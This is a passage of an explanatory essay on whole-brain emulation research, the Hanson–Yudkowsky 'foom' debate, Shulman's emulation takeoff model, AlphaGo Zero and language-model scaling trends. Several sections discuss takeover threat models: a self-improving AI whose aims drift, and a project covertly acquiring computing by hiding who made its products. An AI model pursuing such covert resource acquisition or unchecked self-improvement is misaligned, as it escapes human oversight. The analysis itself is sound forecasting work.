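Here *α* is the strength of one synapse from a cell of type *A* to a cell of type *B*. Nobody had measured these strengths across the system, or how quickly each cell type reacts, or its resting voltage.

Lappalainen's team found the values by training. They converted frames of the animated film *Sintel* into signals from the fly's light receptors and fed them through the model. A second network used the activity of some of the model's neurons to estimate the speed and direction of motion in each part of the scene. Training adjusted the unknown values until these estimates were good, but left the synapse counts and signs as they were on the map.

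The team did not train the model on recordings from fly neurons, but its cells came to behave like the real ones. Some responded to brightening and others to dimming, and two types, T4 and T5, became sensitive to the direction of motion, as they are in flies. This resemblance depended heavily on having the right signs and wiring, and training alone did not produce it.

The researchers could do this only because decades of work had shown that this part of the brain detects motion, which gave them a training objective. They used their knowledge of what the circuit does to fill gaps in their knowledge of its components, which is nearly the reverse of Hanson's plan. Nobody could write down such an objective for most parts of most brains.

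### The embodied fly of 2026

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, and then eats. The Decoder reported the company's account in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The website Human Progress reposted an announcement that called the achievement the first brain upload with multiple behaviors. The announcement gave the accuracy of Shiu's model as 95 percent, but Zanichelli and colleagues give it as 91 percent.

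Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team, including Shiu, who now leads engineering there, joined his brain model to Lappalainen's visual model and to a virtual fly body that another group had published. Every 15 milliseconds the program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from the brain toward the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 of them. The program converts this activity into simple instructions such as "turn" or "go forward", and separate controllers, trained to imitate the walking of real flies, move the legs. The engineers set by hand how much turning a given amount of firing produces. Eon Systems describes the visual model's activity as "decorative" because it barely affects what the virtual fly does.

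About two weeks later Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, posted a reply. As The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* explains, her team connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They trained a network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the virtual fly walked. Worms have no legs, so a realistic walk can't be evidence that the brain controlling the body is a fly's. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that a random network, attached to the body in the same way, might also produce a walking fly. Shiu largely accepted the criticism and told The Transmitter that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

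The two accounts differ on how Eon trained the walking, but in both it comes from training rather than from the connectome. There is better evidence for the links from dust to grooming and from sugar to feeding, because Shiu's team had tested those circuits against real flies before the brain model had a body. The video adds little to those tests. Comparing the virtual fly with an otherwise identical one whose connections were shuffled would show how much the wiring contributes.

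The fly's brain alone may also not explain all of its behavior. *Nature* published a map of the fly's entire nervous system in June 2026, and The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes how local circuits spread through the body work together to coordinate behavior. A model of the brain alone has to replace those circuits with something else, and Eon used trained controllers.

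### Predicting a mouse's visual cortex

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece mapped synapse by synapse is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the whole, and most of that map still needs human correction. Researchers who build models of mammalian cortex from individual neurons have therefore had to guess much of the wiring. The Blue Brain Project modeled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex and connected cells whose computer-generated branches passed close to each other, then removed connections until the densities matched measurements. The resulting activity resembled recordings in several ways, but different combinations of cell and synapse settings can produce similar activity, so the resemblance doesn't show that the model has the right mechanism. The Allen Institute's model of mouse visual cortex, for example, matched the firing rates and direction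 preferences of real cells. A later study found that the flow of current through the model's layers didn't match recordings until the researchers changed connection strengths and added feedback connections.

In 2025 Wang and colleagues modeled the mouse visual cortex from its recorded activity instead of its wiring. They showed mice natural movies and recorded 900 minutes of activity from 67,000 neurons, along with the animals' pupil positions and running speed. They then trained a network to predict each neuron's activity. One part of the network computes what image reached the retina, given where the eye was pointing, and another tracks the animal's behavior. A shared core processes both, and a final stage converts the core's activity into a prediction for each recorded neuron. The team combined data from eight mice by keeping the core fixed and retraining only the parts around it, which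 gave more accurate predictions than training a separate network from scratch for each mouse.

They tested the network on visual stimuli it had not been trained on and compared its predictions with new recordings, using a correlation score that allows for random variation in the neurons' responses. The simulated cells also responded to lines at the same angles, and to the same positions in the visual field, as the real cells they represented.

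With deep learning, nobody had to know how even a single type of cortical cell processes signals. The network doesn't explain how the cortex produces the activity, because the weights in its core don't correspond to particular synapses. A researcher can use it to predict what a neuron will do when the mouse sees a certain picture, but can't cut a given connection in the model and expect to learn what cutting it in the mouse would do. In the terms Zanichelli and colleagues use, it is a simulation and not an emulation. Its designers also can't read how it makes its predictions.

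Better experiments can bring a fitted model somewhat closer to the mechanism. Benjamin Cowley and his colleagues filmed 459 pairs of courting flies. In each experimental group, the males had one of 23 types of visual neuron silenced. When the researchers trained a network on those males' behavior, they set the corresponding unit to zero, so the network had to learn what each type contributed. The training data included no neural recordings, yet the activity of the network's units had a 35 percent correlation with that of the real neurons. The network is still far from a copy, but it could have reproduced the behavior without matching the neurons this well.

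### Is a model fitted to recordings a copy?

If a network can learn to predict part of a mouse's brain, it might one day learn to predict a person's. Researchers would record someone's brain activity and behavior for a long time, train a network to predict each moment from the moments before it, and then let it run on its own predictions. Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, calls this "brain imitation learning" and thinks it gets too little attention. Supporters point out that engineers can usually train a network to imitate an existing one more efficiently than they can train one from scratch, and that a human brain is, in effect, a network that has already been trained. They also note that the method requires no understanding of the brain's algorithms.

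Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, replied that the result would not be an emulation in the sense that matters to most people who want one. Some of them hope to survive as software. Suppose a man was kissed in fourth grade and has not thought about it since. The memory may be stored in his synapses, but it will not appear in recordings of his brain activity, so a network trained on them can't learn it. Others want emulations for safety, because if you trust a friend, you can trust an exact copy of your friend. Byrnes argued that this doesn't apply to a fitted model. Human motivation depends heavily on hunger, pain, hormones and the state of the body, and the brain handles these in deep regions that are hard to record, so the model of that part of the person would be guesswork based on the rest.

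Language models learn a good deal about how people think from text alone, and he accepted that brain recordings might add something useful. But he thought the safety case for such a system was much weaker than for a true copy, and that it would need careful thought about situations unlike the training data. He also doubted that engineers would bother with brain recordings, since they have an enormous amount of online video and very little brain data.

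Experiments on worms suggest how much data the method might need. Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Each doubling of the data cut the prediction error by a factor of about 1.57. At that rate, predicting two minutes of activity would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. This estimate may be somewhat high, because the networks received no information about what the worms were sensing. Still, a person made by brain imitation learning would have to run for years on its own predictions, and any error in one prediction would become part of the input for the next.

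### How would anyone know that a copy works?

Koene took part in the 2007 workshop behind the emulation roadmap. In 2014 he complained to MIRI that the roadmap dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and did not address system identification, which means working out what an unknown device does from its input and output signals. He pointed to work on an artificial hippocampus, a replacement for part of the brain's memory system, as an example of how to do this.

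In a later interview on the podcast *Brain Inspired*, Koene said he used to emphasize, as the roadmap did, how little understanding a copy needs. He now called that view "a bit naïve", because it assumes that researchers have collected the right data, converted them correctly into the settings of a model, and chosen the right kind of model. Researchers need to test all of these assumptions, and to check that a model of a hippocampus works like a human one, they must know a good deal about how human hippocampi work. Koene still thought that researchers could copy a particular man, Steve, without a theory of Steve, because the scan would supply what is peculiar to him, but that they would need to know a lot about human brains in general.

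The fly results support him. Shiu's team could check their predictions because other biologists had spent years studying feeding and grooming, and Lappalainen's could recognize success because they knew how T4 and T5 cells ought to behave. Biologists don't have comparable knowledge of most of the fly's 140,000 neurons. Researchers could instead compare a model with recordings, which wouldn't require a theory, but nobody has yet recorded even 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time. A mismatch would also show only that something was wrong, not where. Steve's friends could fairly test a finished emulation of him by talking to it and noticing if it wasn't Steve, but that wouldn't be much help to an engineer whose half-built hippocampus does nothing recognizable.

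Byrnes (2023) draws a stronger conclusion in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, which opposes a view he associates with Hanson, among others. He thinks Hanson's comparison with porting fails because people understand perfectly how computers run programs, and nobody understands neurons that well. Their biology is intricate, and researchers may not think to measure some important details without a theory suggesting that they matter. In practice, Byrnes argues, the builders would need a good grasp of the brain's algorithms to make up for what they didn't know about its parts. Anyone who understood the algorithms that well could write an AI that used similar ones and left out most of the biology. He therefore expects brain-like AI to come before emulation. He guessed that emulation might be a century away but did not rule out brain-like AI within 20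 or 30 years.

The weaker step in Byrnes's argument is the one from emulating to designing. Researchers might know enough about the hippocampus to test a copy without knowing enough to invent a substitute, just as a music teacher can hear a wrong note in a sonata she could never have composed. Shiu's model, which used crude parts and no theory, also did better than one would expect from Byrnes's argument. But Lappalainen's model fits the argument well, since knowledge of what the circuit does made up for missing facts about its cells. Whether or not Byrnes is right, AI may come before brain emulation, because language models have become very capable without anyone working out the brain's algorithms.

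### What is feasible now

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to emulating small brains. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a network with as many neurons as a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed. But they had estimated its wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, so the network had very little in common with a human brain besides its size.

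Mapping has improved fastest. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that mapping a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, wrote for Asimov Press in 2026 that mapping one could now take about five years and cost between $100 million and a few hundred million. Researchers can expand brain tissue with a swelling gel so that its synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes, label neurons with distinctive combinations of proteins, and use software for most of the proofreading.

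Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, within three to eight years, given about $100 million. This roughly agrees with Koene's guess in 2014 that a first draft of a fly emulation was at least 15 to 17 years away, which would mean 2029 to 2031. Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, at around $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s, at tens of billions. He says the costs could be ten times higher and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. He expects the first human emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not be copies of anyone in particular.

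Recording neurons' activity has not kept up with mapping their connections. Because light scatters in brain tissue, researchers have no prospect of soon recording every neuron in a brain much larger than a fly's. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest learning from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry predict its behavior, then applying this to mammals. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google is preparing a suitable dataset, having recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single young zebrafish and then imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope.

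The rule that connects structure to behavior may well be another trained network. If so, the builders of a mouse emulation could have a working model of every cell without a readable account of how any cell works. They would need even less understanding than Hanson expected, but they would also find it harder to diagnose errors in the copy.

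## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and AlphaGo Zero

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world in weeks or months, a scenario they called "foom". Much of the argument was about what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly a few deep insights about design, while Hanson thought it was mostly a vast stock of accumulated know-how that no single team could produce alone.

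### Insight or accumulated content

In *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky wrote that most of evolution's innovations make others possible without changing how evolution searches for them. A very few improve the search itself, and his main example is sex. Evolution had produced brains with hardly any improvements of that kind, so he expected a self-improving AI, which could keep rewriting its own methods, to progress much faster.

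He made a similar argument from chimpanzees. A human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a very similar design, yet humans are far more powerful, so small changes in design can apparently matter a great deal. Hanson thought this change mattered because it let people pass knowledge to one another. If so, the gain could happen only once, and most of humanity's power came from the knowledge that accumulated afterwards.

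Hanson and Yudkowsky both used "architecture" for the general design of a mind and "content" for what fills it. Hanson's idea of content included facts such as the capital of France, anything that helps a mind direct its attention well, and the working habits of farms and industries. In *Shared AI Wins* he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical design. Yudkowsky asked whether that wasn't how a baby grows up. Hanson replied that a baby inherits a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that adults then guide its attention and tell it many things. He thought an AI would likewise have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

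Hanson admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team had spent decades typing common-sense facts into a database so that a program could reason from them. He expected AIs to use Cyc long before they could learn from ordinary human writing. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge of the real world. He suggested replacing its English words with meaningless labels and seeing what it could still do.

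Yudkowsky set out his position in *What I Think, If Not Why*, which lists his claims without the arguments for them. He wrote that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that architecture is mostly deep insights. He gave as a typical example the Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects that lets a program calculate how likely each cause is from the effects it has observed. The same few rules work for diseases or engine faults. He expected a well-designed mind to need less data and less computing than a human does. He thought a few programmers could teach it at first, and later it could learn from the large amount of material already in electronic form.

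At some point such an AI would be able to improve its own design, and each improvement would help it find the next. Yudkowsky thought the rise would probably look fast to humans, but he didn't insist on a week and said his argument would still hold if it took two years. Hanson complained in *What Core Argument?* that the scenario seemed to need about sixty doublings of capability in roughly a week, far more than almost any specialist in AI or economic growth would predict. Yudkowsky answered that he had in mind some years of slower growth first. He also thought an AI could go well beyond the human level just by correcting the obvious faults in human thinking. Hanson objected that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

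### What the lack of understanding meant to each of them

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky recalled a man telling him that neural networks were wonderful because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is a fact about the person who has it, so it can't be what makes the networks work. He then listed five ways people persuade themselves that they can build intelligence without understanding it. They might run the best available neural network on a computer as powerful as a brain, wait for the Internet to become complicated enough to think, or type in common sense, as Cyc's staff were doing. They might also copy a brain piece by piece or rerun natural selection inside a computer. He conceded that the last two would work eventually, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon.

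Yudkowsky compared people in the AI field to alchemists who memorized what various acids did and complained about how hard it was to make gold, but knew no chemistry. He wrote that people who don't know how intelligence works tend to conclude that it is inherently chaotic, although they are only entitled to say that they don't know. Hanson commented that some systems really are just a mass of details, and that the record of AI research gave little reason to expect many powerful insights. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist and whether anyone will find them soon are different questions.

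That reply weakens the argument that progress must be gradual because nobody understands intelligence. There may be a simple theory that nobody has thought of yet, and the first team to think of it could get far ahead. But Hanson's argument rested on his belief that minds resemble cells and economies, which have no single secret to discover, more than on ignorance about intelligence. He would presumably have held that belief even if psychology had been much further advanced.

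Yudkowsky's other complaint was about safety. He told the man who liked neural networks that even if somebody did build an AI without understanding it, they could not predict that anything good would come of it. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes what he expected by default. Researchers with shallow insights build an AI that can improve itself. It makes haphazard changes that increase its ability, and its aims may drift along the way. Eventually it becomes clever enough to change itself reliably, and from then on it keeps whatever aims it happens to have. Yudkowsky wanted a design guaranteed to keep the same aims through a billion successive changes, and he said testing could not provide that guarantee. His list gives no reason, but the payroll program suggests one. A test covers only the conditions that somebody thought to try, and this AI would go on to rewrite itself.

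In this account, researchers can produce a sudden rise in capability with only shallow insights, but they would need deep insight to make it safe.

### Small improvements to copied brains

Hanson wrote *Emulations Go Foom* to show how a fast change could happen without one project taking over. He expected dozens of groups to try emulation once an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within ten years, and the others would learn which mistakes to avoid. When one succeeded, investors would rush to fund its rivals. Hanson couldn't imagine many ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead.

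Hanson thought the first emulation would probably cost too much to be useful. Its makers would try many shortcuts in the software, checking each time that the emulated person stayed sane. He expected them to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude quite easily, then find further savings hard. A few insights might bring large gains, but most gains would come "from many small improvements". The first team to make an emulation might not be the first to sell one, or the one with the cheapest in the end. Success would also depend on suppliers, regulators and thousands of production details. He pointed out that Doug Engelbart had foreseen in broad outline how computer tools would help people make better computer tools, but Engelbart's team never got rich from it.

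Hanson also thought rival firms learn each other's secrets, because they can hire each other's staff and copy each other's products. By contrast, chimpanzees could not acquire the innovations that made human brains better, which is why humans got so far ahead of them.

Yudkowsky was surprised by the suggested efficiency gain of several orders of magnitude. He could accept that someone might emulate a whole bird without understanding flight, but making the emulation that much more efficient without understanding flight seemed to him a much stronger claim. He added that anybody who could do that to a human brain and keep it sane could also make it smarter. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, as Sandberg and Bostrom also expected.

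Some savings of this kind seem possible without a theory, since a team can delete a detail, talk to the emulation, and restore the detail if something is wrong. Jonas and Kording found that many transistors in their simulated chip were individually dispensable. But even if an engineer could safely remove them all at once, which is doubtful, the chip would shrink by less than half. Hanson needed a much larger reduction, and whether brains contain that much waste is as uncertain as how much detail an emulation needs.

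### When the copies do the engineering

Carl Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, argued that emulations could still bring a sudden takeoff, even if improving them was as laborious as Hanson said. Once a project can run an emulated engineer for less than an engineer's salary, it no longer needs to hire anyone. It can make as many copies of its best people as its computers allow, and speed them up so that they learn any skills they lack. Computing power then becomes the main limit on research.

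Shulman described this with three quantities. The stock of research, *s*, is the total number of researcher-years spent on improving the design. Hardware, *h*, is the amount of computing the project has. Efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on how much research the project has already done. The project therefore has *h* times *e* researchers at work, and each adds a researcher-year to the stock every year:

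d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*)

Shulman described this in words, and a reader asked for an explanation with equations. Shulman gave no formula for *e*, so any numbers are only an illustration. A simple choice is *e* = *k* · *s*^*p*, where *k* is a constant and *p* sets how strongly research raises *e*. If *p* is 1, doubling the stock of research doubles the number of researchers that a computer can run. If *p* is 0.5, the project has to quadruple its research to double that number, and if *p* is 2, doubling the research quadruples it. Let *s* start at 1 and *hk* equal 0.1 per year.

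| *p* | First doubling of *s* | Second doubling | First doubling with 100 times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 30 days |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 25 days |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 18 days |

When *p* is 1, *s* doubles at regular intervals. When *p* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and when *p* is above 1, each takes less time. If *p* is 2, the formula makes *s* infinite after ten years, which only means that something not included in the formula would have to intervene by then.

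More hardware speeds up all three cases by the same factor. Even with *p* at 0.5, a project with a hundred times the hardware could increase its research 256-fold in three years instead of three hundred. Diminishing returns would eventually slow it down, but a lot could happen before then. Shulman therefore cared a lot about where a project might suddenly get more computers. A government could hand over a large share of the country's server farms. A private firm could sell music and games made by sped-up emulations without saying who had made them, or secretly approach a few dozen billionaires.

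Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". He said that making money from emulations doesn't make a firm especially good at improving them, and that anyone else with money can pay for research too. Yudkowsky answered that the project with the cheapest emulations also gets the cheapest research. Hanson counted the real cost of that research as the wages the firm could have earned by renting its emulations out. Shulman replied that only the first project would know how to make cheap emulations, and that while this lasted, its money would buy far more research than anyone else's.

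Hanson estimated that the leader would be about a year ahead. With *p* at 1, a project adds about 10 percent to its research in a year on the original hardware, but multiplies it by about 22,000 with a hundred times the hardware. So a one-year lead may be harmless or overwhelming, depending on how much computing the leader can get before its rivals learn the method. Hanson expected leaks, and Shulman replied that companies often keep technical secrets for months and armed forces for much longer.

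If nobody understands how an emulated brain works, *p* is probably lower than it would be otherwise. Engineers who can only remove details and see what happens will use up the easy savings, and each later saving will take more trials. But the emulated researchers would also have a working brain that they could stop, copy, alter and restore, which no neuroscientist has ever had. Shulman expected them to use it to find out precisely how minds work, and then perhaps to write an AI by hand. If they succeeded, *p* might increase. The initial lack of understanding is therefore a reason to expect a slower rise, but it doesn't show that the rise would be slow.

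### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had first learned from the games of human experts. They used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and looked ahead by playing out many possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned without examples of human play or features designed by people who knew the game.

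AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it explored how the game might continue, which usually led it to a better choice than its neural network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network so that its guesses came closer to the choices found through exploration and its forecasts of the winner came closer to the actual results. Better guesses improved the next round of exploration. After three days, the program was playing above human level, and it became the strongest version of AlphaGo so far.

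In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program used none of what people had learned about Go over centuries, and it played better. As he understood Hanson, accumulated knowledge of that kind was supposed to stop an AI from improving quickly. Hanson had also expected an AI company to depend on parts from many other companies, but one laboratory built AlphaGo Zero with a fairly simple design. Yudkowsky allowed that Google's special chips might be part of the reason nobody else could easily repeat the result. He was also struck by the speed of progress. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind hardly bothered with human opponents, and no program had needed to redesign itself.

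Hanson replied that he had never denied that AI could improve quickly at a narrow task. He said a foom would require one small system to overtake the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer scientists already had a number of simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line through data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, and doubted that it was close to the last one they would need. He thought architecture matters a lot for a single simple tool, but that programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, where the details matter more.

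Several readers thought Hanson gave the result too little weight. One pointed out that AlphaGo Zero improved on its predecessors by having fewer parts, whereas developers usually improve software by adding them. Hanson's model does make that a little surprising. But Go is unusually well suited to learning without human help, because the rules are complete, a computer can play as many games as needed, and the winner is always clear. No comparable simulator exists for contract law. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players can't see everything their opponent is doing, started by learning from recordings of human games.

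By the end of training, the program also had plenty of content, which it had produced itself and stored in weights that nobody can read as advice about Go. DeepMind's engineers understood the learning method well enough to simplify it, but this did not enable them to explain a particular move. AlphaGo Zero therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim that a good design can replace a lot of human knowledge, though it does not show that people have to understand what such a design produces.

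### How the predictions turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective written about fifteen years after the debate, reviews some 700 pages of it for claims that events had since tested. Overall, it slightly favors Hanson.

| Point in dispute | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | No use as a route to AI | Promising | Yudkowsky |
| AI or emulations first | AI | Emulations slightly more likely | Yudkowsky |
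| Moving learned content between AIs | Very hard | Easier as designs converge | Hanson |
| Using one project's improvements in another | Hard | Easier as designs converge | Hanson |
| Computing power | Matters much less than algorithms | Very important | Hanson |
| Knowledge accumulated by humans | A good design can skip much of it | Very important | Unclear |

Yudkowsky was most wrong about computing power. He had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human if someone wrote the right program. Deep learning took off in 2012, when a network called AlexNet recognized photographs much better than its rivals. Its makers had found a way to train a larger network on graphics chips, and for years afterwards much of the progress came from larger machines. A commenter on the retrospective objected that newer language models can match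 older ones ten times their size, which is an improvement in method. But those smaller models still need far more computing power than Yudkowsky had in mind.

It is less clear who was right about sharing, because AI projects easily share design ideas but can easily share what their models have learned only when the models are closely related. AI companies have largely settled on one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and text, much as Hanson predicted. Yudkowsky had expected two AIs to store even their idea of an apple in incompatible ways. The retrospective points out that engineers can combine two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights, if both started out as the same network. Some commenters replied that companies mostly train each new language model from scratch, and that the only way to transfer what one such model has learned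 to another is to train the second on the first's output.

### Who foresaw deep learning?

Hanson thought it was a fantasy to pour raw data into a general design, which is a fair description of how engineers begin training a language model. In a discussion of Cyc on his blog, one commenter asked another about an AI that would skip the tidy databases and go straight to Wikipedia, then Google Books and the open web. Hanson expected Cyc to come first. He was right, though, that an AI would need a way to absorb much of what humans have learned, because language models get most of their ability from human writing. Google's report on its PaLM 2 model listed more authors for its data section than for its architecture section.

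Yudkowsky later said that Hanson's view left no room for anything like GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued for in the debate. He remembered arguing that people design cars even though the human brain has no special region for it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searched the text and could not find this argument, but did find him saying that human-level AI was perhaps ten insights away, or even one or two. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described GPT-4 as the result of hundreds of small improvements to GPT-3, which sounds closer to Hanson's view.

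Readers of the 2008 posts have also argued over whether Yudkowsky said that opaque networks wouldn't work or only that they wouldn't be safe. His defenders point to his exchange with the man who liked neural networks, in which he didn't deny that the networks solved problems but objected that their users didn't know how the networks did so. In the same post he wrote that someone who believes they can build AI without understanding intelligence is "not necessarily" wrong.

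Yudkowsky's critics answer that he named only two methods that would certainly work, and that neural networks were not one of them. He also wrote that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that birds fly, and that you need the concept of lift. One reader replied that the Montgolfier brothers built a balloon while wrongly believing that smoke made it rise. They had seen things float above a fire and could keep trying until something flew.

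The critics have the better case about the tone of the post. A reader in 2008 would have concluded that large neural networks were unpromising, and anyone who acted on that would have missed the most important development in the field. But Yudkowsky didn't say that they could never work. The default disaster he described a few days later begins with an AI built by people with shallow insights, which would make little sense if he thought such people always fail. Training also resembles the simulated evolution that he expected to work eventually, in that both improve a system step by step without anyone having to understand why it works. He underestimated how much less computing training would need than evolution would.

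His warning about safety included the words "even if you could do that". It was about what people could predict if the method worked, so the success of deep learning doesn't refute it.

### Hanson's test and language models

In his reply about AlphaGo Zero, Hanson said that the best evidence of how complicated a broadly capable system has to be is how complicated actual systems of that kind are. He said the human brain was arguably one example, and artificial systems would provide others when they arrived. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, summarizes his general view as the belief that intelligence consists of having many tools, none of them fully general.

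Language models are the closest thing yet to the broad artificial systems Hanson was waiting for, but they fit his view badly in one respect. A single network can translate a letter, write a program and explain a clause in a contract, although nobody gave it a separate tool for each. As with the image recognizers that Lillicrap and Kording described, the code is short and the learned detail is in the weights. Hanson's test gives no clear answer until he says whether to count lines of code, which would make the system simple, or weights, which would make it very complicated.

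Hanson expected the importance of human content to hold back any team working alone, because no team could produce so much knowledge by itself. But people had already written a lot of it down and put it online, where a single laboratory could copy it in a few months, as could its competitors.

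## How gradual and how widely shared language-model progress has been

Language models offer a test of the argument that progress will be gradual and widely shared if nobody understands intelligence. Their builders lack functional understanding, and for several years rival companies have improved them while outsiders have measured the results. The improvement has been fairly steady on average, and since 2024 no model has led for long. Both patterns fit the argument, but they don't show that the lack of understanding caused them.

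### A law found by measurement

Engineers can't work out from a network's design how well it will perform after training. Before paying for a large training run, they train a series of small networks, plot the error of each against the computing it used, and extend the curve. For a language model, the error, or loss, measures how little probability the network gave, on average, to the word (or piece of a word) that really came next. The curve usually has this form, which researchers call a scaling law:

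*L*(*C*) = *E* + *a* · *C*^(−*b*)

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing, because text is partly unpredictable. Engineers choose the values of *a* and *b* that make the curve fit, rather than deriving them from a theory.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) fitted such a curve to networks with up to 29 million weights and found an *E* of 1.9 and a *b* of 0.093. Ten times the computing therefore cuts the removable part of the loss by about 19 percent, since 10^(−0.093) is about 0.81. If the loss starts at 3.9, it falls to about 3.5, and the probability that the network typically gives to the right next word rises from 2 percent to 3 percent. Halving the removable part would take about 1,700 times the computing.

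Other researchers, using different text and a different way of splitting it into pieces, measured an exponent of 0.154, which would make the cut 30 percent. Theorists have suggested that the exponent mostly reflects properties of the text. Engineers could use the curve before this question was settled, because familiarity with how such networks behave was enough.

Results from small networks misled researchers at least once. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws that advised developers with more computing power to use most of it on a larger network rather than on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Since the computing needed grows with the product of the two, a developer with a hundred times more computing power should train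 a network ten times larger on ten times as much text. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to the small size of his networks, weights he had left out of the count, and a setting he had kept constant when he should have varied it.

The 2022 rule is still the basic one for training on text. But developers now add a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards its successes. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), most scaling laws for that stage remain unpublished.

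### Predictable averages and unpredictable abilities

The loss is an average over an enormous number of words. Arithmetic, chess notation and Welsh grammar each contribute a tiny part of it, so a network could suddenly become good at one of them without visibly changing the loss curve.

In a well-known example recounted in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), a model with 6 billion weights got 1 percent of the answers right on a test of three-digit addition, and one with 13 billion got 8 percent. A model with 175 billion got 80 percent. A 2022 paper described many such jumps and called them emergent abilities, meaning abilities that nobody could predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

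Some of the suddenness comes from scoring only whole answers. If every answer had four digits and a model had the same chance of getting each one right, scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent on whole answers would correspond to getting about 32, 53 and 95 percent of the digits right. That rise is much smoother, given that the last model is thirteen times the size of the second. A follow-up to the 2022 paper found that several other jumps also disappeared with a more graded score, though Krakauer and colleagues note that further studies have questioned how general this is.

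A graded score is also easier to choose once the results are known. To forecast the jump, engineers would have needed to know in advance that digit accuracy would rise smoothly, and how high it must be to be useful. Someone adding up invoices still needs the whole answer to be right. So a company may forecast its next model's loss quite well and still be unsure what the model will be able to do.

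### The pace since 2023

For a broader measure of ability, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They give each model *m* a capability *K* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*, along with a number *α* for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability:

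score(*m*, *b*) = *σ*(*α*(*b*) · (*K*(*m*) − *D*(*b*)))

The function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Researchers can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks.

Epoch AI estimates that the best available model's score on this index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Epoch AI reports that since the first of these appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen in a nearly straight line at 14 points a year, while models without reasoning have gained only 6 points a year. The group also tested for a change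 of pace on four measures and found strong evidence for it on three.

The exact size and date of the change are less certain. Epoch AI advises caution about scores from before 2023. Ho and colleagues found that the slope after April 2024 was 1.95 times the earlier slope, just below the factor of 2 they had set for declaring an acceleration. When they ran the same procedure on made-up data with no acceleration, they still detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average.

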